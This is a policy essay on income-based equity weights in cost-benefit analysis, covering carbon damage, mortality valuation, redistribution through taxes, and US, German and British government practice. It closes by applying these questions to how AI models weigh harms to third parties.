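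Two studies found higher values of ε. One estimated 1.5 to 1.7 from trends between 1940 and 1980. The other found an average of 1.4 across workers in a single year but still recommended 1.0 for policy. Viscusi adds that ε describes how the value changes with a worker's own earnings, whereas OMB's weights depend on household income.

If ε is 0.6 and η is 1.4, the weights more than offset the lower value. A death at half the reference income then counts about 1.7 times as much as one at the reference income, and a death at a tenth of it counts 6.3 times as much. Viscusi concludes that either the weights are too steep or OMB should have weighted deaths as well.

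He is right that the evidence doesn't support an exact offset. But the factor of 6.3 is hard to believe as a measure of well-being, because it implies that a poor person loses far more by dying than a richer person does. More likely, 1.4 is too high, or wages for risky work are a poor guide to what people lose by dying.

One can also defend an equal value without any claim about elasticities. Viscusi has long argued that when public money pays to reduce risks, society doesn't value people's lives according to their incomes. On that view, OMB's rule is sound but its reason for the rule is wrong. A developer could follow the same rule by giving every death the same value and applying equity weights to everything else. This requires a social cost of carbon that separates deaths from other damage, which the single $190 figure doesn't do.

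### The effect on the social cost of carbon

Shimberg ran the GIVE model with all three treatments, using an η of 1.24, an ε of 1 and world average income as the reference. The first two columns use Bressler and co-authors' 2021 estimate of heat and cold deaths, and the last uses GIVE's standard estimate.

| Treatment of deaths | Total cost per tonne | Deaths only | Deaths only, standard estimate |
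|---|---|---|---|
| National value based on income | $231 | $138 | $87 |
| One global average value | $380 | $287 | $77 |
| Equity weights on all damage | $504 | $376 | $84 |

In the first two columns, giving every death the same value doubles the total cost of deaths because most of them occur in poor countries. Equity weights raise that cost further because η is higher than ε. When Shimberg set both to 1 and removed the model's random variation, the two treatments gave identical results, as the proof predicts. If deaths get the global average value and only the other damage gets weights, as under OMB's rule, her figures add up to about $414.

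The last column moves in the opposite direction because GIVE's standard estimate puts more of the deaths in richer, cooler countries. It predicts a smaller rise in mortality in Somalia than in the United States. Using a global average value therefore lowers the monetary value assigned to many of the deaths.

The effect of equity weights therefore depends heavily on where people are expected to die. With American income as the reference, the weights multiply Shimberg's total by about 6 under the standard estimate and by almost 11 under the other estimate. The first multiple is similar to those Prest and colleagues found. Bressler's 2025 dissertation, *Life, Death, and Pigouvian Taxes*, finds that 83 percent of the deaths from an extra tonne occur in low and lower-middle-income countries. His estimate ranges from $237 to $3,567 a tonne across approaches that US policy had allowed. He concludes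 that the relative value of lives in rich and poor countries now matters more than the discount rate.

In *Valuing Deaths Caused by Climate Change*, Bressler and Heal (2022) recommend reporting the number of deaths per tonne before putting a price on them. If a developer did this, critics could see how much of a penalty comes from the scientific estimate of deaths and how much from the value placed on each life.

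### Vulnerability

People call someone vulnerable when their body is easily harmed, when they have little money, or when they belong to a group that has suffered discrimination or neglect. The estimate of harm should account for physical sensitivity, and the equity weight should account for income. Past mistreatment by itself changes neither the harm nor the value of a dollar to the person, so counting it requires a separate moral argument.

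Physical sensitivity varies with the hazard and the place. In *Valuing the global mortality consequences of climate change accounting for adaptation costs and benefits*, Carleton, Jina and colleagues (2022) used data from 40 countries and found that extreme heat and cold raise death rates most among the elderly. Bressler, however, found that in Mexico people under 35 accounted for 75 percent of recent heat deaths, while people aged 50 and over accounted for 96 percent of cold deaths. A general score that treated old age as vulnerability would therefore direct protection from heat in Mexico to the wrong people.

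The choice between counting deaths and counting years of life also matters for the Mexican results. People under 35 account for 87 percent of the years lost to heat, so counting years would give the young even more weight. Shimberg recounts that a Bush administration proposal in 2002 valued the death of an older American at $2.3 million and other deaths at $3.7 million. After protests in several cities against the "senior death discount", the Environmental Protection Agency dropped age-adjusted values in 2003.

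Income already affects many estimates of physical harm, because richer people can afford cooling and heating. In Shimberg's model, holding incomes at their 2020 level instead of letting them grow raises the cost of deaths from $287 to $617 a tonne, even when every life is given the same value. The predicted deaths already include poverty's effect on risk, so multiplying them by a poverty score would count that effect twice.

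Vulnerability indices make this mistake easy because they usually combine income with health and other characteristics. Suppose traffic would do $10 of harm to a street whose residents had average health, but this street's high asthma rate raises the harm to $15. The residents have half the reference income, so at η = 1.4 the penalty is about $40. If the developer then multiplies by 1.5 because the street scores high on an index for poverty and asthma, the penalty rises to about $59, even though the $40 already accounted for both.

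An index is more useful when the developer has no good local estimate of harm. It might identify places where few people have insurance, where residents lack cars to escape a flood, or where many cannot read official warnings. These conditions can make the same event do more damage, so the developer should use them to adjust the estimate of harm and leave income out of any further multiplier. For carbon, a national index based largely on income would mostly repeat the equity weights.

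A multiplier for past mistreatment would have to be justified by the mistreatment alone. A government might owe special care to a community it had deliberately exposed to pollution, even if the residents were now no poorer or sicker than anyone else. It is less clear why that obligation would pass to a private developer.

US policy has not kept these grounds separate. The Biden administration's Justice40 policy required 40 percent of the benefits of government programmes to go to disadvantaged groups. Viscusi writes that agencies defined those groups by many different characteristics and used their own weights, and that OMB's guidelines did not explain whether the income weights should also apply.

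### Distance and standing

Kaufman lists deciding who has standing as the first step of a benefit-cost analysis. The table applies Prest and colleagues' three options for counting people abroad to a user with the median American income. All three calculations use η = 1.4 and ρ = 0.1 percent, and assume for illustration that a tenth of the damage falls in the United States.

| Treatment of people abroad | Damage per tonne | Most the assistant would spend to avoid 0.2 tonnes |
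|---|---|---|
| No standing | $17 | $3 |
| Standing with a weight of one | $165 | $33 |
| Standing with income weights | $1,300 | $260 |

Even if an analysis gives people abroad a weight of one, it can still value their deaths less by using an income-based value of a statistical life. An analysis can also mention harms abroad without putting a money value on them. In Bressler and Heal's example, a 1996 NASA statement on the International Space Station considered deaths from falling debris in the United States and elsewhere but gave them no money value.

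The argument for impartiality is that a person's well-being matters equally wherever they live. The argument is stronger for climate change because the harm crosses borders without the victims' consent, and the victims have no vote in the country that causes it. Impartiality also has a practical justification, because if every country counted only its own losses, each would ignore most of the damage it caused, and all could end up worse off. Impartiality also applies to time. With a ρ of 1.5 percent, the well-being of someone 47 years from now counts half as much as ours. A developer who doesn't discount people for living abroad should explain why it is acceptable to discount them for living later.

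Defenders of special obligations reply that governments answer to the citizens who fund them, and that people may put their families and communities first. This argument is most convincing when the question is whom to help. A father may spend his money on his own daughter's schooling rather than a stranger's, but that doesn't entitle him to burn his rubbish under the stranger's window to save on collection fees. Emissions are closer to burning the rubbish than to paying for the schooling.

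Someone who accepts special obligations to compatriots does not have to ignore foreigners completely. Suppose a developer gives the well-being of people abroad a tenth of the weight of compatriots' well-being but keeps the income weights. The damage is then about $145 a tonne, close to the conventional global figure of $165, which counts everyone's dollars equally.

Estimates of η based on foreign aid are low, but this may be because donors care less about foreigners. If so, the estimates already include a discount for distance, and a developer who used one and also reduced the weight on people abroad would count distance twice.

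### A product without a home population

A government that favours its own people knows who they are. This is less clear for a company with users in many countries, because several groups could count as its own people and each would be an awkward choice.

An assistant could count harm only to people in its developer's country. An American company's assistant planning a trip for a user in Kenya would then count harm to Americans and ignore harm to the user's neighbours. If it used each user's country instead, two passengers on the same flight would face different penalties for the same emissions, perhaps $3 for an American and almost nothing for someone from Luxembourg, because so little of the world's damage falls there. Emigrants, dual citizens and travellers would need further rules.

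Favouring the company's customers would be worse. Harm to a stranger would count only if the stranger used the product, so harm to people too poor to use it would not count. On Bressler's estimate, most of the deaths from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide occur in countries where many such people live.

Giving everyone standing avoids these arbitrary lines. The developer can still put users first by scaling down the whole penalty. A driver in Nairobi and one in Ohio would then each have an assistant that favours them over strangers without needing to check the strangers' nationality.

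## Is redistribution better left to taxes and transfers?

Many economists who want more equality still object to equity weights, because they think a government can help poor people more cheaply by giving them money. Layard and Glaister describe this as the view of most economists in their *Introduction* to cost-benefit analysis. The objection is convincing when one government taxes everyone involved and adjusts its taxes to offset the harm. No government does this for the victims of carbon emissions, so an assistant's practical alternative to equity weights is a donation from the user.

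Supporters of this objection would still want a penalty for harm to third parties, but with every weight set to one.

### A house worth $25,000

Viscusi uses a house to show the waste. A household with an income of $25,000 owns a house worth $25,000, which the government could protect from a flood. With η = 1.4 and a median income of $75,000, the household's weight is 4.656, so a weighted analysis supports spending up to $116,400 to save the house. If taxpayers paid the owner $70,700 instead of spending $116,400 on protection, the owner would lose the house, but both the owner and the taxpayers would end up $45,700 better off.

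Those gains are based on protection costing the full $116,400. If it cost $40,000, both sides could still gain from a smaller payment, such as $30,000. If it cost less than $25,000, protection would be worthwhile in both a weighted and an unweighted analysis, and there would be no waste.

Viscusi warns that paying flood victims more than their houses are worth rewards them for rebuilding in the same place, yet his $70,700 payment is nearly three times the value of the house. A government could avoid this incentive by giving money to poor households whether or not a flood hits them.

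Harberger (1978) made the general case against weights. According to a reply, *On the Use of Distributional Weights in Social Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1980), he objected that weights differing too much between people can justify very inefficient projects and lead to regressive marginal tax rates.

Harberger's *Introduction to Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2008) illustrates the first objection with a project that brings $500 to people with an average weight of 1.5 and imposes $1,000 in costs on people with an average weight of 0.5. The project loses $500 before weighting but gains $250 after weighting, so it passes the weighted test. A direct payment of $500 would help the same people just as much at half the cost.

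Harberger also supposes that a third of the money raised for a payment is lost to administration and to the damage that taxes do to the economy. Taxpayers then give up $750 to deliver $500, which is still better than the project. On that assumption, a payment beats any project that costs more than 1.5 times what it delivers. Weights of 0.8 for the losers and 1.2 for the winners would set the same limit, because their ratio is 1.5. Weights with a higher ratio would approve projects that do worse than a payment. For carbon the ratio is much higher, since at η = 1.4 someone with a tenth of the reference income has a weight of 25.

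The objection about tax rates is weaker, because rates that fall as income rises need not make the tax burden regressive. Weighted calculations tend to produce such rates because raising the rate in a low tax bracket discourages work in that bracket but also collects money from everyone above it. In Harberger's example, the rate on an extra dollar falls from 30 to 22 percent, but the share of income paid in tax rises from 15 percent at $40,000 to 21 percent at $200,000.

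Harberger and Viscusi write about public spending, but their arithmetic also applies to an assistant. If a user has the reference income, an assistant using a weight of 5 would spend up to $5 of the user's money to spare a poor person $1 of harm. That person would rather have the $5. Even if a third of it were lost in the transfer, they would receive $3.33. Giving the money directly is the better choice unless more than 80 percent is lost.

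### Why taxes waste less

A supporter of weights may reply that taxes are wasteful too, because people work less when they keep less of what they earn. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, answer that redistribution discourages work however a society carries it out. Suppose high earners pay 30 percent of their income in tax, and an inefficient legal rule takes another 1 percent and gives it to the poor. The high earners keep 69 cents of each extra dollar, just as they would with an efficient rule and a 31 percent tax. Their incentive to work is the same in both cases, but the inefficient rule also wastes resources in the activity it governs. Legal scholars call this the double distortion argument.

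Kaplow and Shavell's longer example concerns accident law. Under the efficient rule, people pay for the harm they cause, and everyone's expected accident costs are $1,000. Under the redistributive rule, damages depend on income, so the rich take too much care and the poor take too little. The table compares the redistributive rule with the efficient rule plus a steeper income tax. A minus sign marks a payment from the government.

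| Income | Redistributive rule: accident costs and tax | Efficient rule: accident costs and tax | Total in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $500 − $2,000 | $1,000 − $2,500 | −$1,500 |
| $50,000 | $1,250 + $8,000 | $1,000 + $8,250 | $9,250 |
| $100,000 | $2,000 + $18,000 | $1,000 + $19,000 | $20,000 |

At every income, a person's total burden is the same under either policy, so nobody has a reason to work more or less. But if incomes are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, the steeper tax raises $250 more per person, the amount the redistributive rule wasted. The government can use that money to make everyone better off.

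Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *Distributional Objectives Should Affect Taxes but Not Program Choice or Design*, had already proved a similar result for government programmes. If a programme is worth b(z) to a person with income z, the government can add that amount to the person's tax:

T′(z) = T(z) + b(z)

Everyone then has the same well-being and the same reason to work as before the programme, and the government has collected the whole benefit. It can do this with any programme that meets the proof's conditions, so the programme with the largest unweighted net benefit leaves the most money to share out. This holds however much the society cares about its poorest members, because the society can share out the money as it likes.

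Part of the argument for leaving redistribution to taxes and transfers applies to an assistant that weights the user's own costs as well as the harm. Under that rule, people would pay more to avoid emissions as they earned more, much as they pay more income tax. One product would have little effect on how much people work, but it would also redistribute very little.

### What the proofs require

Above all, the case for leaving redistribution to taxes and transfers requires taxes to adjust. Weisbach (2024), in *Redistribution with Political Constraints*, notes that Kaplow and Shavell's result assumes the tax and transfer system changes to counteract any effect a legal rule has on the distribution of income. Without the steeper tax in the accident example, switching to the efficient rule would still save $250 per person on average, but it would cost the poorest people $500 each.

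Hylland and Zeckhauser also assume that the government observes everyone's income without error and that people with the same income receive the same benefit. Their proof fails if the benefit depends on a person's ability or on how much leisure they take, because the government cannot observe either and so cannot tax it.

These failures don't automatically favour the poor. Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Should Legal Rules Favor the Poor*, give the example of yachting, which is time-consuming. An income tax already leads people to work too little, so making yacht owners pay extra damages for accidents could be efficient if it led them to sail less and work more. But flying to a holiday resort by private jet saves time, so by the same reasoning lower damages might be efficient there. The adjustment depends on how an activity affects work, not on who takes part in it.

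Differences within an income group matter more for climate damage. One farmer may lose a crop to drought while a neighbour with the same income loses nothing, and an income tax treats them alike. Hylland and Zeckhauser accept that taxes cannot correct this, and they note that poorer people are less able to bear risk. That is a reason to take extra care with risks to the poor, but a developer can do so without raising the weight. A family without insurance would pay more than its average loss to avoid the risk, and the developer can include that extra amount in the harm hᵢ.

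### Transfers that never happen

Taxes do not adjust to compensate everyone harmed by carbon emissions. Kaufman notes that American policymakers have ways to compensate someone in Pittsburgh who loses from a policy, but the domestic tax system does not reach a future resident of Bangladesh. He cites a 1995 paper by Kenneth Arrow and co-authors, who thought a modern analysis should address "whether compensation is likely to occur" and not just whether it could.

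Hylland and Zeckhauser concede much of this. Their result describes a society that sets all its taxes and programmes in a single decision. They write that if a society made those decisions independently, a group that wanted redistribution should pursue it through both taxes and programmes. A developer has no control over taxes. Layard and Glaister reach a similar conclusion for a government agency that is certain no cash will be redistributed, though they add that people disagree about which constraints to take as given.

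The residential street is a harder case for supporters of weights, because the driver and the residents probably pay taxes to the same government, which could offset the harm through its benefits system. But Kaplow and Shavell say that tax policymakers need to know about the distributive effects of legal rules, and a finance ministry seems unlikely to notice that assistants send more traffic down streets in poor neighborhoods.

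Voters may also block transfers that a government could make. *Redistribution For Realists* (Liscow 2022) reports new evidence that many people resist redistribution through taxes and transfers but accept it for necessities such as food, transport and housing. In a blog post on Liscow's earlier work, Shaviro (2019) explains that Liscow accepts the double distortion argument, at least for the sake of discussion, and asks what happens if following it leads to too little redistribution because voters dislike cash transfers. Hylland and Zeckhauser had already written that a group might help the poor more by campaigning for housing subsidies than for cash grants. Harberger's explanation is that the people who pay for aid judge it by their own idea of what is good for the recipients.

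This evidence gives only modest support to equity weights in an assistant. If people care about food and housing in particular, a developer should give extra weight to lost meals and damaged homes, whereas an equity weight applies to every dollar a poor person loses. The evidence is also about what people accept as public policy, and a user who is happy to pay for public housing may still object to spending $150 more on a flight.

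Politics can also work against equity weights. Kaplow and Shavell doubt that courts could redistribute much income without legislators noticing and presumably undoing it. Hylland and Zeckhauser note that a programme for one group of poor people may make richer people less willing to fund other transfers. Similarly, a user who has paid extra for a cleaner flight might give less to charity. *When Should the Legal System Help Redistribute Income* (Goldin and Liscow, 2026) discusses institutional and political factors that can make redistribution through legal rules more or less desirable, so political obstacles alone do not settle the question.

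### Weights based on the cost of a transfer

Hendren (2014), in *Efficient Welfare Weights*, weights benefits to people at each income in proportion to what the government must spend to give them one more dollar. Giving a poor household $1 might cost the government $1.50, for example, because the transfer leads people to work less and pay less tax. A project that brings the household $1 of benefit would then be worth up to $1.50, since helping it equally through taxes would cost that much.

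Weights of this kind address the complaint about waste, because a project fails the test under them when the tax system could achieve the same result at lower cost. They also avoid the dispute over whether people share a utility function. Hendren notes that they match the social preferences under which the existing tax schedule would be optimal, but he argues that even someone who dislikes that schedule has a reason to use them. In Viscusi's example, where the median household has a weight of one, a weight of 4.656 for the household on $25,000 would be right only if the government had to spend $4.656 to deliver a dollar to that household.

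Hendren estimates his weights from American income tax returns, so the weights don't cover a farmer in Bangladesh, who neither pays American taxes nor receives American benefits.

A developer could apply the same idea to donations. If a share L of each gift never reaches the recipient, delivering one dollar costs

1 / (1 − L)

A user who is willing to donate should not pay more to spare a poor person a dollar of harm than it would take to get a dollar to an equally poor person through a gift, because the gift would help more. If a third of the gift never reaches the recipient, the limit is $1.50. For the education aid to Zambia that Del Campo and colleagues examined, where reported leakage ran from 89 to 94 percent, the limit would be about $9 to $17. Unlike an equity weight, this limit does not depend on η.

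### Donating instead

For the user with the median American income, the cleaner flight costs $150 more and avoids 0.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide. With η = 1.4 and ρ = 0.1 percent, those emissions do about $50 of damage in plain dollars and $390 in weighted ones, an average equity weight of 7.8. The table adds the option of donating to people with the same average weight as the people the emissions harm.

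| Choice | Cost to the user | Weighted harm | Weighted gain from the donation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner flight | $150 | $0 | $0 | −$150 |
| Cheaper flight, no donation | $0 | $390 | $0 | −$390 |
| Cheaper flight, $75 donation, one third lost | $75 | $390 | $390 | −$75 |
| Cheaper flight, $150 donation, one third lost | $150 | $390 | $780 | +$240 |
| Cheaper flight, $150 donation, nine tenths lost | $150 | $390 | $117 | −$423 |

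If a third of the money is lost, a $75 donation delivers $50, which is enough that poor people as a group lose nothing, and the user spends $75 less than on the cleaner flight. A $150 donation is better than the cleaner flight as long as less than two thirds of it is lost. At the leakage reported for Zambia, the cleaner flight is much better.

Harberger picked one third as an illustration, and the Zambian figures are for education aid, so neither of these leakage rates measures the cost of giving cash to a household. Before recommending a donation, a developer would need to know how much the charity spends on delivery and how much its recipients benefit.

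The second row shows what happens if the user keeps the $150. An assistant that booked the cheaper flight because the user *could* donate would have the same weakness as the Kaldor-Hicks test, which relies on compensation that nobody pays. So the assistant should count a donation only if the user has agreed to make it and would not have given the money anyway.

The fourth row is more awkward because each dollar the user donates does $5.20 of weighted good whether or not the user flies. An assistant using the same calculation would therefore recommend a donation with every hotel booking and grocery order until the user was much poorer. Harberger argues that weights have many implications that most people would not accept, and this is probably one of them.

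### Harming and not giving

A supporter of weights can resist that implication by arguing that harming people is worse than failing to help them. The assistant would then have to account for the damage a flight does, but the user could keep the rest of their money. Kaplow and Shavell's proof does not rule this out, because they discuss the overall distribution of income and set aside any claim to payment based on what people deserve.

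This distinction also counts against donating as a substitute for avoiding harm. Someone who breaks a neighbour's window still owes the neighbour for it after donating the cost of the repair to a food bank. Similarly, a gift to a family in Kenya does not protect a farmer in Bangladesh from floods. Paying someone else to cut emissions by 0.3 tonnes would come closer to avoiding the harm, since it would spare the same people the same damage. If the cut were real and cost less than $150, the user could take the cheaper flight without adding to the harm.

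Utilitarians reject the distinction because they consider the farmer's loss just as bad whether the user caused it or failed to prevent it. The distinction is also hard to apply strictly to diffuse harms, because almost everything people buy causes some emissions. A flat ban on harming others would rule out nearly everything an assistant could book.

A weaker version would multiply all harm by the same number above one, whether the victims are rich or poor, since a rich neighbour has as much right to an unbroken window as a poor one. The assistant would book the cleaner flight only if that number were above 3, because the unweighted damage is $50 and the flight costs $150 more. Justifying equity weights requires the separate claim that losing a dollar hurts a poorer person more.

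A developer who accepts both claims can weight harms by income without having the assistant push users to give their money away. But the assistant would then have less reason to count what poor workers and farmers gain from a user's spending. Cancelling a holiday does not harm a hotel worker the way a flood does, so the worker's lost wages might count for little or nothing, and the assistant would again be biased against buying from poor countries.

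## What have governments decided about equity weights?

Germany's environment agency builds equity weights into the carbon values it recommends. The United States let its agencies use equity weights from March 2024 but withdrew permission less than a year later. Britain's official guide to appraising policy includes a method for weighting. Acland, who supports equity weighting, says real examples are still rare in any country.

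### The American guidelines

OMB published a draft of its new Circular A-4 in April 2023 and the final version that November. Under the final text, agencies "may choose" to weight benefits and costs by income. An agency that did so could present the weighted total as its main estimate or as a supplement, but it also had to publish the traditional unweighted total and each group's net benefit in undiscounted dollars.

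Under the suggested method, the agency calculates each income group's net benefit in unweighted dollars, multiplies it by the weight at that group's median income, and adds up the results. Suppose a rule costs households at twice the median income $100 million and brings households at half the median $50 million. The unweighted total is a loss of $50 million. At η = 1.4, the weighted costs are $38 million and the weighted benefits are $132 million, for a gain of $94 million. The agency would have had to show both totals, so readers could have seen that the case for the rule depended on the weights.

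OMB also objected to calling the traditional total "unweighted", because counting every dollar equally is itself a choice of weights.

### The economists' letter

In August 2023, thirteen past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis and two former editors of its journal wrote to the official in charge of the revision. In their letter, *Former SBCA presidents on Circular A-4* (2023), they supported updating the guidelines and welcomed the draft's advice on describing who gains and who loses, but wanted OMB to remove the part on weights. They argued that economists have no accepted principles for comparing one person's well-being with another's, and that few if any regulatory analyses report how both costs and benefits fall across income groups. They added that agencies usually lack the experience or tools to find out.

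They also argued that if the guidelines seemed to favour particular policies, a later administration would probably replace them with guidelines that suited its own policies, and regulation would swing back and forth.

The letter matters because of who signed it, but it is not the society's official position. *Advice on Guidance*, an article by a former president who was still an officer at the time, explains that its author would have signed, but that neither the author nor the sitting president did so because they didn't want the letter to seem official. The signatories include Harberger and Viscusi, whose objections to weights were discussed earlier, so the letter partly repeats criticism they had already made individually.

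Other economists supported the revision. OMB (2023) reports 4,498 public comments and quotes a group of 102 economists who thought the changes would bring federal practice closer to current research. They were praising the whole document, which also changed the discount rate and the treatment of effects abroad. OMB also quotes favourable remarks from Viscusi and another signatory, Joseph Cordes, who both opposed the weights when they reviewed the draft.

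The final Circular A-4 kept the draft's weights and its η of 1.4. In *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025) identify one new restriction: agencies should not treat a weighted estimate as primary if it is less informative than the traditional one. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) writes that agencies had to present the traditional results as "primary", but the circular required only that they present them.

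### One analysis in an appendix

Acland, who worked on a 2024 analysis by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes it as the first distributional weighting analysis to appear in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The analysis covered a rule that would have required makers of cosmetics containing talc to have the talc tested for asbestos. The weights are in an appendix to FDA's *Testing Methods for Detecting and Identifying Asbestos in Talc-Containing Cosmetic Products*, and the summary table at the front gives only unweighted dollar amounts.

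The weights could hardly have affected the decision. A law required the FDA to set testing standards, and the agency estimated that they would cost about $3.5 million a year and bring only $60,000 in benefits. The benefits included only savings from fewer product recalls, because the FDA lacked the data to put a value on the illnesses prevented. Costs were nearly sixty times as large as benefits, so no weight close to those Acland reports for the people affected would have closed the gap. The analysis shows that an agency could carry out the calculation, but not that a government chose a different policy because of it.

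The FDA withdrew the proposal in November 2025. According to *FDA Withdraws “Standardized” Asbestos Testing Proposal for Talc-Containing Cosmetics* (2025), a law firm's alert, the agency intends to reconsider the rule and issue it again. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Withdraws Asbestos in Cosmetics Rule Citing Impacts on Drugs* (2025) reports two reasons, both unrelated to equity weights: unintended effects on products such as drugs and the need for a reliable test.

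### Rescission

The memorandum that rescinded the new guidelines and restored the 2003 version is dated 12 February 2025 in OMB's list, although Cordes dates their end to January. By then, the new guidelines had applied to proposed rules for just under a year and to most final rules for six weeks. In April, OMB's director also rescinded the companion guidelines for federal spending programmes, which contained the same weight formula, and restored the 1992 version (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

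The signatories' prediction came true within fifteen months of the final text. This is only weak evidence that the weights caused the reversal, because the new administration threw out the whole document, including its lower discount rate and its advice on counting effects abroad. It might have done so even without the section on weights.

President Trump also moved against the social cost of carbon in Executive Order 14154, "Unleashing American Energy", and OMB issued guidance on the relevant section in May 2025. The Environmental Protection Agency's $190 estimate had never included equity weights, and an agency can't apply weights to carbon damage if it leaves that damage out of its analysis.

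OMB's list of memoranda shows no new version of Circular A-4 as of late June 2026. Cordes wrote in February that the 2003 version was still the guiding document. That version mentions distribution only briefly.

### Germany and Britain

Germany's Umweltbundesamt weights damage abroad relative to German income, which gives its values of €345 and €990 a tonne. Its table omits the unweighted values that OMB's rule would have required.

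The agency recommends these values, but that does not show how often German ministries use them. The values have lasted longer than the American permission. The agency published its latest table in July 2026, well after OMB rescinded its guidelines.

The Green Book is the British government's counterpart to Circular A-4. Acland writes that most existing examples of weighting follow the guidelines in one of the two. Analysts divide the people affected into income bands, assign each band a share of every cost and benefit, and apply the weight for the middle of the band.

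Cordes reports that the British government uses an η of 1.0 to set its discount rate of 3.5 percent, but a value chosen for discounting does not determine the equity weights for people alive today.

British practice has not always been consistent. In 2007, Anthoff and Tol complained that the government was weighting climate damage but not other harms. A government can therefore use weights for one purpose without accepting them as a general principle.

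### Who ends up paying?

The argument over whether agencies can use weights is mostly about data. An agency has to know the incomes of the people who gain from a rule and of those who ultimately pay for it, who may not be the companies it regulates. Cordes suggests adapting the methods that the US Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office already use to work out who really bears a tax.

Acland looks for survey data on people who resemble those affected. For the talc rule, he and a co-author used household purchase records to identify the customers and a Federal Reserve survey to estimate shareholders' incomes. For a proposed rule on heat at work, he selected workers from a census survey by occupation, industry and state, and combined their records with weather data.

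He then calculates each group's average weight, which he calls a population weight. Someone who knows the total cost to a group in unweighted dollars can multiply it by this weight. The table gives some of his results for three proposed rules, including one to raise the pay of staff in Head Start, a federal programme for young children.

| Group affected | Rule | Population weight |
|---|---|---|
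| Families with children in Head Start | Teachers' pay | 4.17 |
| Customers, for the cost of higher prices | Talc | 1.96 |
| Customers, for the benefits | Talc | 1.40 |
| Workers exposed to heat | Heat | 1.02 |
| Head Start teachers | Teachers' pay | 0.71 |
| Taxpayers | Teachers' pay | 0.51 |
| Households that own shares | Talc | 0.45 |

Several of these weights surprised Acland. He had expected Head Start teachers to have a weight well above one because their pay is low, but many live with someone who earns much more. The customers in the talc example benefit from the rule and pay for it, but the costs fall more heavily on the poorer ones. If the benefits were $10 million and the costs $9 million, weighting would turn a gain of $1 million into a loss of about $3.6 million.

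The weight for a company's owners depends on a bold assumption about who benefits from nonprofits. Nonprofits, such as universities and charitable foundations, hold almost 40 percent of American shares. Acland assumes that the benefits of their work are spread evenly over the population, which gives them a weight of 2.04. Combining this with the weights for household shareholders and pension funds gives all owners a weight of 1.03. If nonprofits mainly benefited people near the median income, their weight would be about one and the owners' weight would fall to roughly 0.6. An analyst could therefore treat the same cost to companies as falling on typical Americans or on fairly rich ones, depending on who they assume benefits from nonprofits.

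An amount of money spread evenly across the population gets a weight of about two because poor people's high weights raise the average more than rich people's low weights reduce it. By the same reasoning, if an assistant's decisions cost every American the same small amount, the harm would count about double.

The heat rule's benefits exceed its costs whether customers or owners pay, though the ratio changes. Without weights, the benefits are $9.2 billion and the costs $7.8 billion, a ratio of 1.18. Acland estimates that customers would bear 44 percent of the costs and owners the rest, which gives a weighted ratio of 1.29. With his weights, the ratio would be about 1.15 if customers paid everything and 1.41 if owners did.

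The result for the Head Start rule is more sensitive to the weights. Without them, the rule's benefits to staff are $1.18 billion and its costs to taxpayers are $1.89 billion, so it fails the traditional test with a ratio of 0.62. Acland reports that weighting raises the ratio to 1.015, just above break-even. But multiplying the benefits by his weight for teachers gives $841 million, not the $980 million he reports, and a ratio of 0.87. The difference may come from other staff, for whom he calculated a separate weight. Neither ratio includes benefits to the children, whose families have by far the highest weight in the table.

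Acland also finds errors in the standard method. One is using the weight at the midpoint of an income band, which understates the band's average weight. For a band from half the median to the median, the midpoint weight is 1.50 at η = 1.4, but the average is 1.60 if people are spread evenly across the band. He recommends averaging the midpoint weight with the mean of the weights at the two ends, which gives 1.66, closer but slightly too high. Another error is using incomes before taxes and benefits, which makes poor households look poorer than they are and inflates their weights.

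He has rebutted the claim that the data don't exist, at least for these three rules. His work is weaker evidence that ordinary agency staff could do the same, since he is a specialist and each analysis required its own assumptions. He replies that many agency economists are as skilled as he is, and that having ChatGPT write code saved him a lot of time.

Cordes doubts that the weights have a sound basis and thinks a single weighted total hides whether a rule is efficient. Better data would not resolve these objections. He would rather show who gains and who loses, and leave the weighting to elected officials. At a minimum, he wanted agencies to present the traditional result before the weighted one. OMB's requirement to publish both totals largely met that request.

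Supporters and critics agree that analysts need worked examples. In *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025), Fraas, Graham, Viscusi and colleagues discuss problems with models and data, and suggest that agencies work with the National Science Foundation to produce worked examples for different types of regulation. *Proposed Revisions to Circular A-4*, the Manhattan Institute's comment letter on the 2023 draft, proposed a similar research programme and training for government analysts. Acland fears that without more detailed instructions most analysts will conclude that weighting is impossible, and he plans to publish a free manual with code.

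## What distributional judgments do AI models already make?

In one set of tests, an AI model valued some people's lives about ten times as highly as others', and differences in income do not explain the pattern. In its written guidance, Anthropic tells its models to consider how many people a harm affects and how vulnerable they are, but it assigns no numbers to either. The usual method of training models on human preferences also gives some people more weight than others, often without anyone choosing the weights.

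### Written guidance

Governments that weight harms by income publish a formula or a table of values, whereas AI developers describe in prose how they want their models to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) does this for Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority on Claude's values, but warns that Claude may not always live up to it.

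The constitution distinguishes the people Claude acts for, such as users, from people whose interests it should merely take into account. If a user's wishes conflict with the wellbeing of third parties, Claude should act like a contractor who follows the client's plans but obeys the safety codes that protect everyone else.

Anthropic lists eight considerations that affect how much weight a possible harm deserves. They include the harm's probability and severity, the number of people affected, whether Claude causes it directly, and the vulnerability of those involved. The list and the surrounding section contain no numerical weights and do not mention income.

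The penalty formula counts ten dollars of harm the same whether one resident bears it or twenty share it. Anthropic considers widespread harms generally worse than contained ones, but does not say whether this holds when the total harm is the same. A diffuse harm is more concerning because it affects many people, but less concerning because each person loses little.

The example of vulnerability in Anthropic's constitution for Claude concerns users. Claude should be more careful in a consumer app than with a developer testing the model, because vulnerable people are more likely to use the app. A farmer whom a drought could ruin would presumably count as vulnerable too, but Claude has to make that judgment itself. The constitution also lists, in no particular order, values that Claude must balance. They include equal and fair treatment of all individuals, which opponents of equity weights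 could cite, and the protection of vulnerable groups, which supporters could cite.

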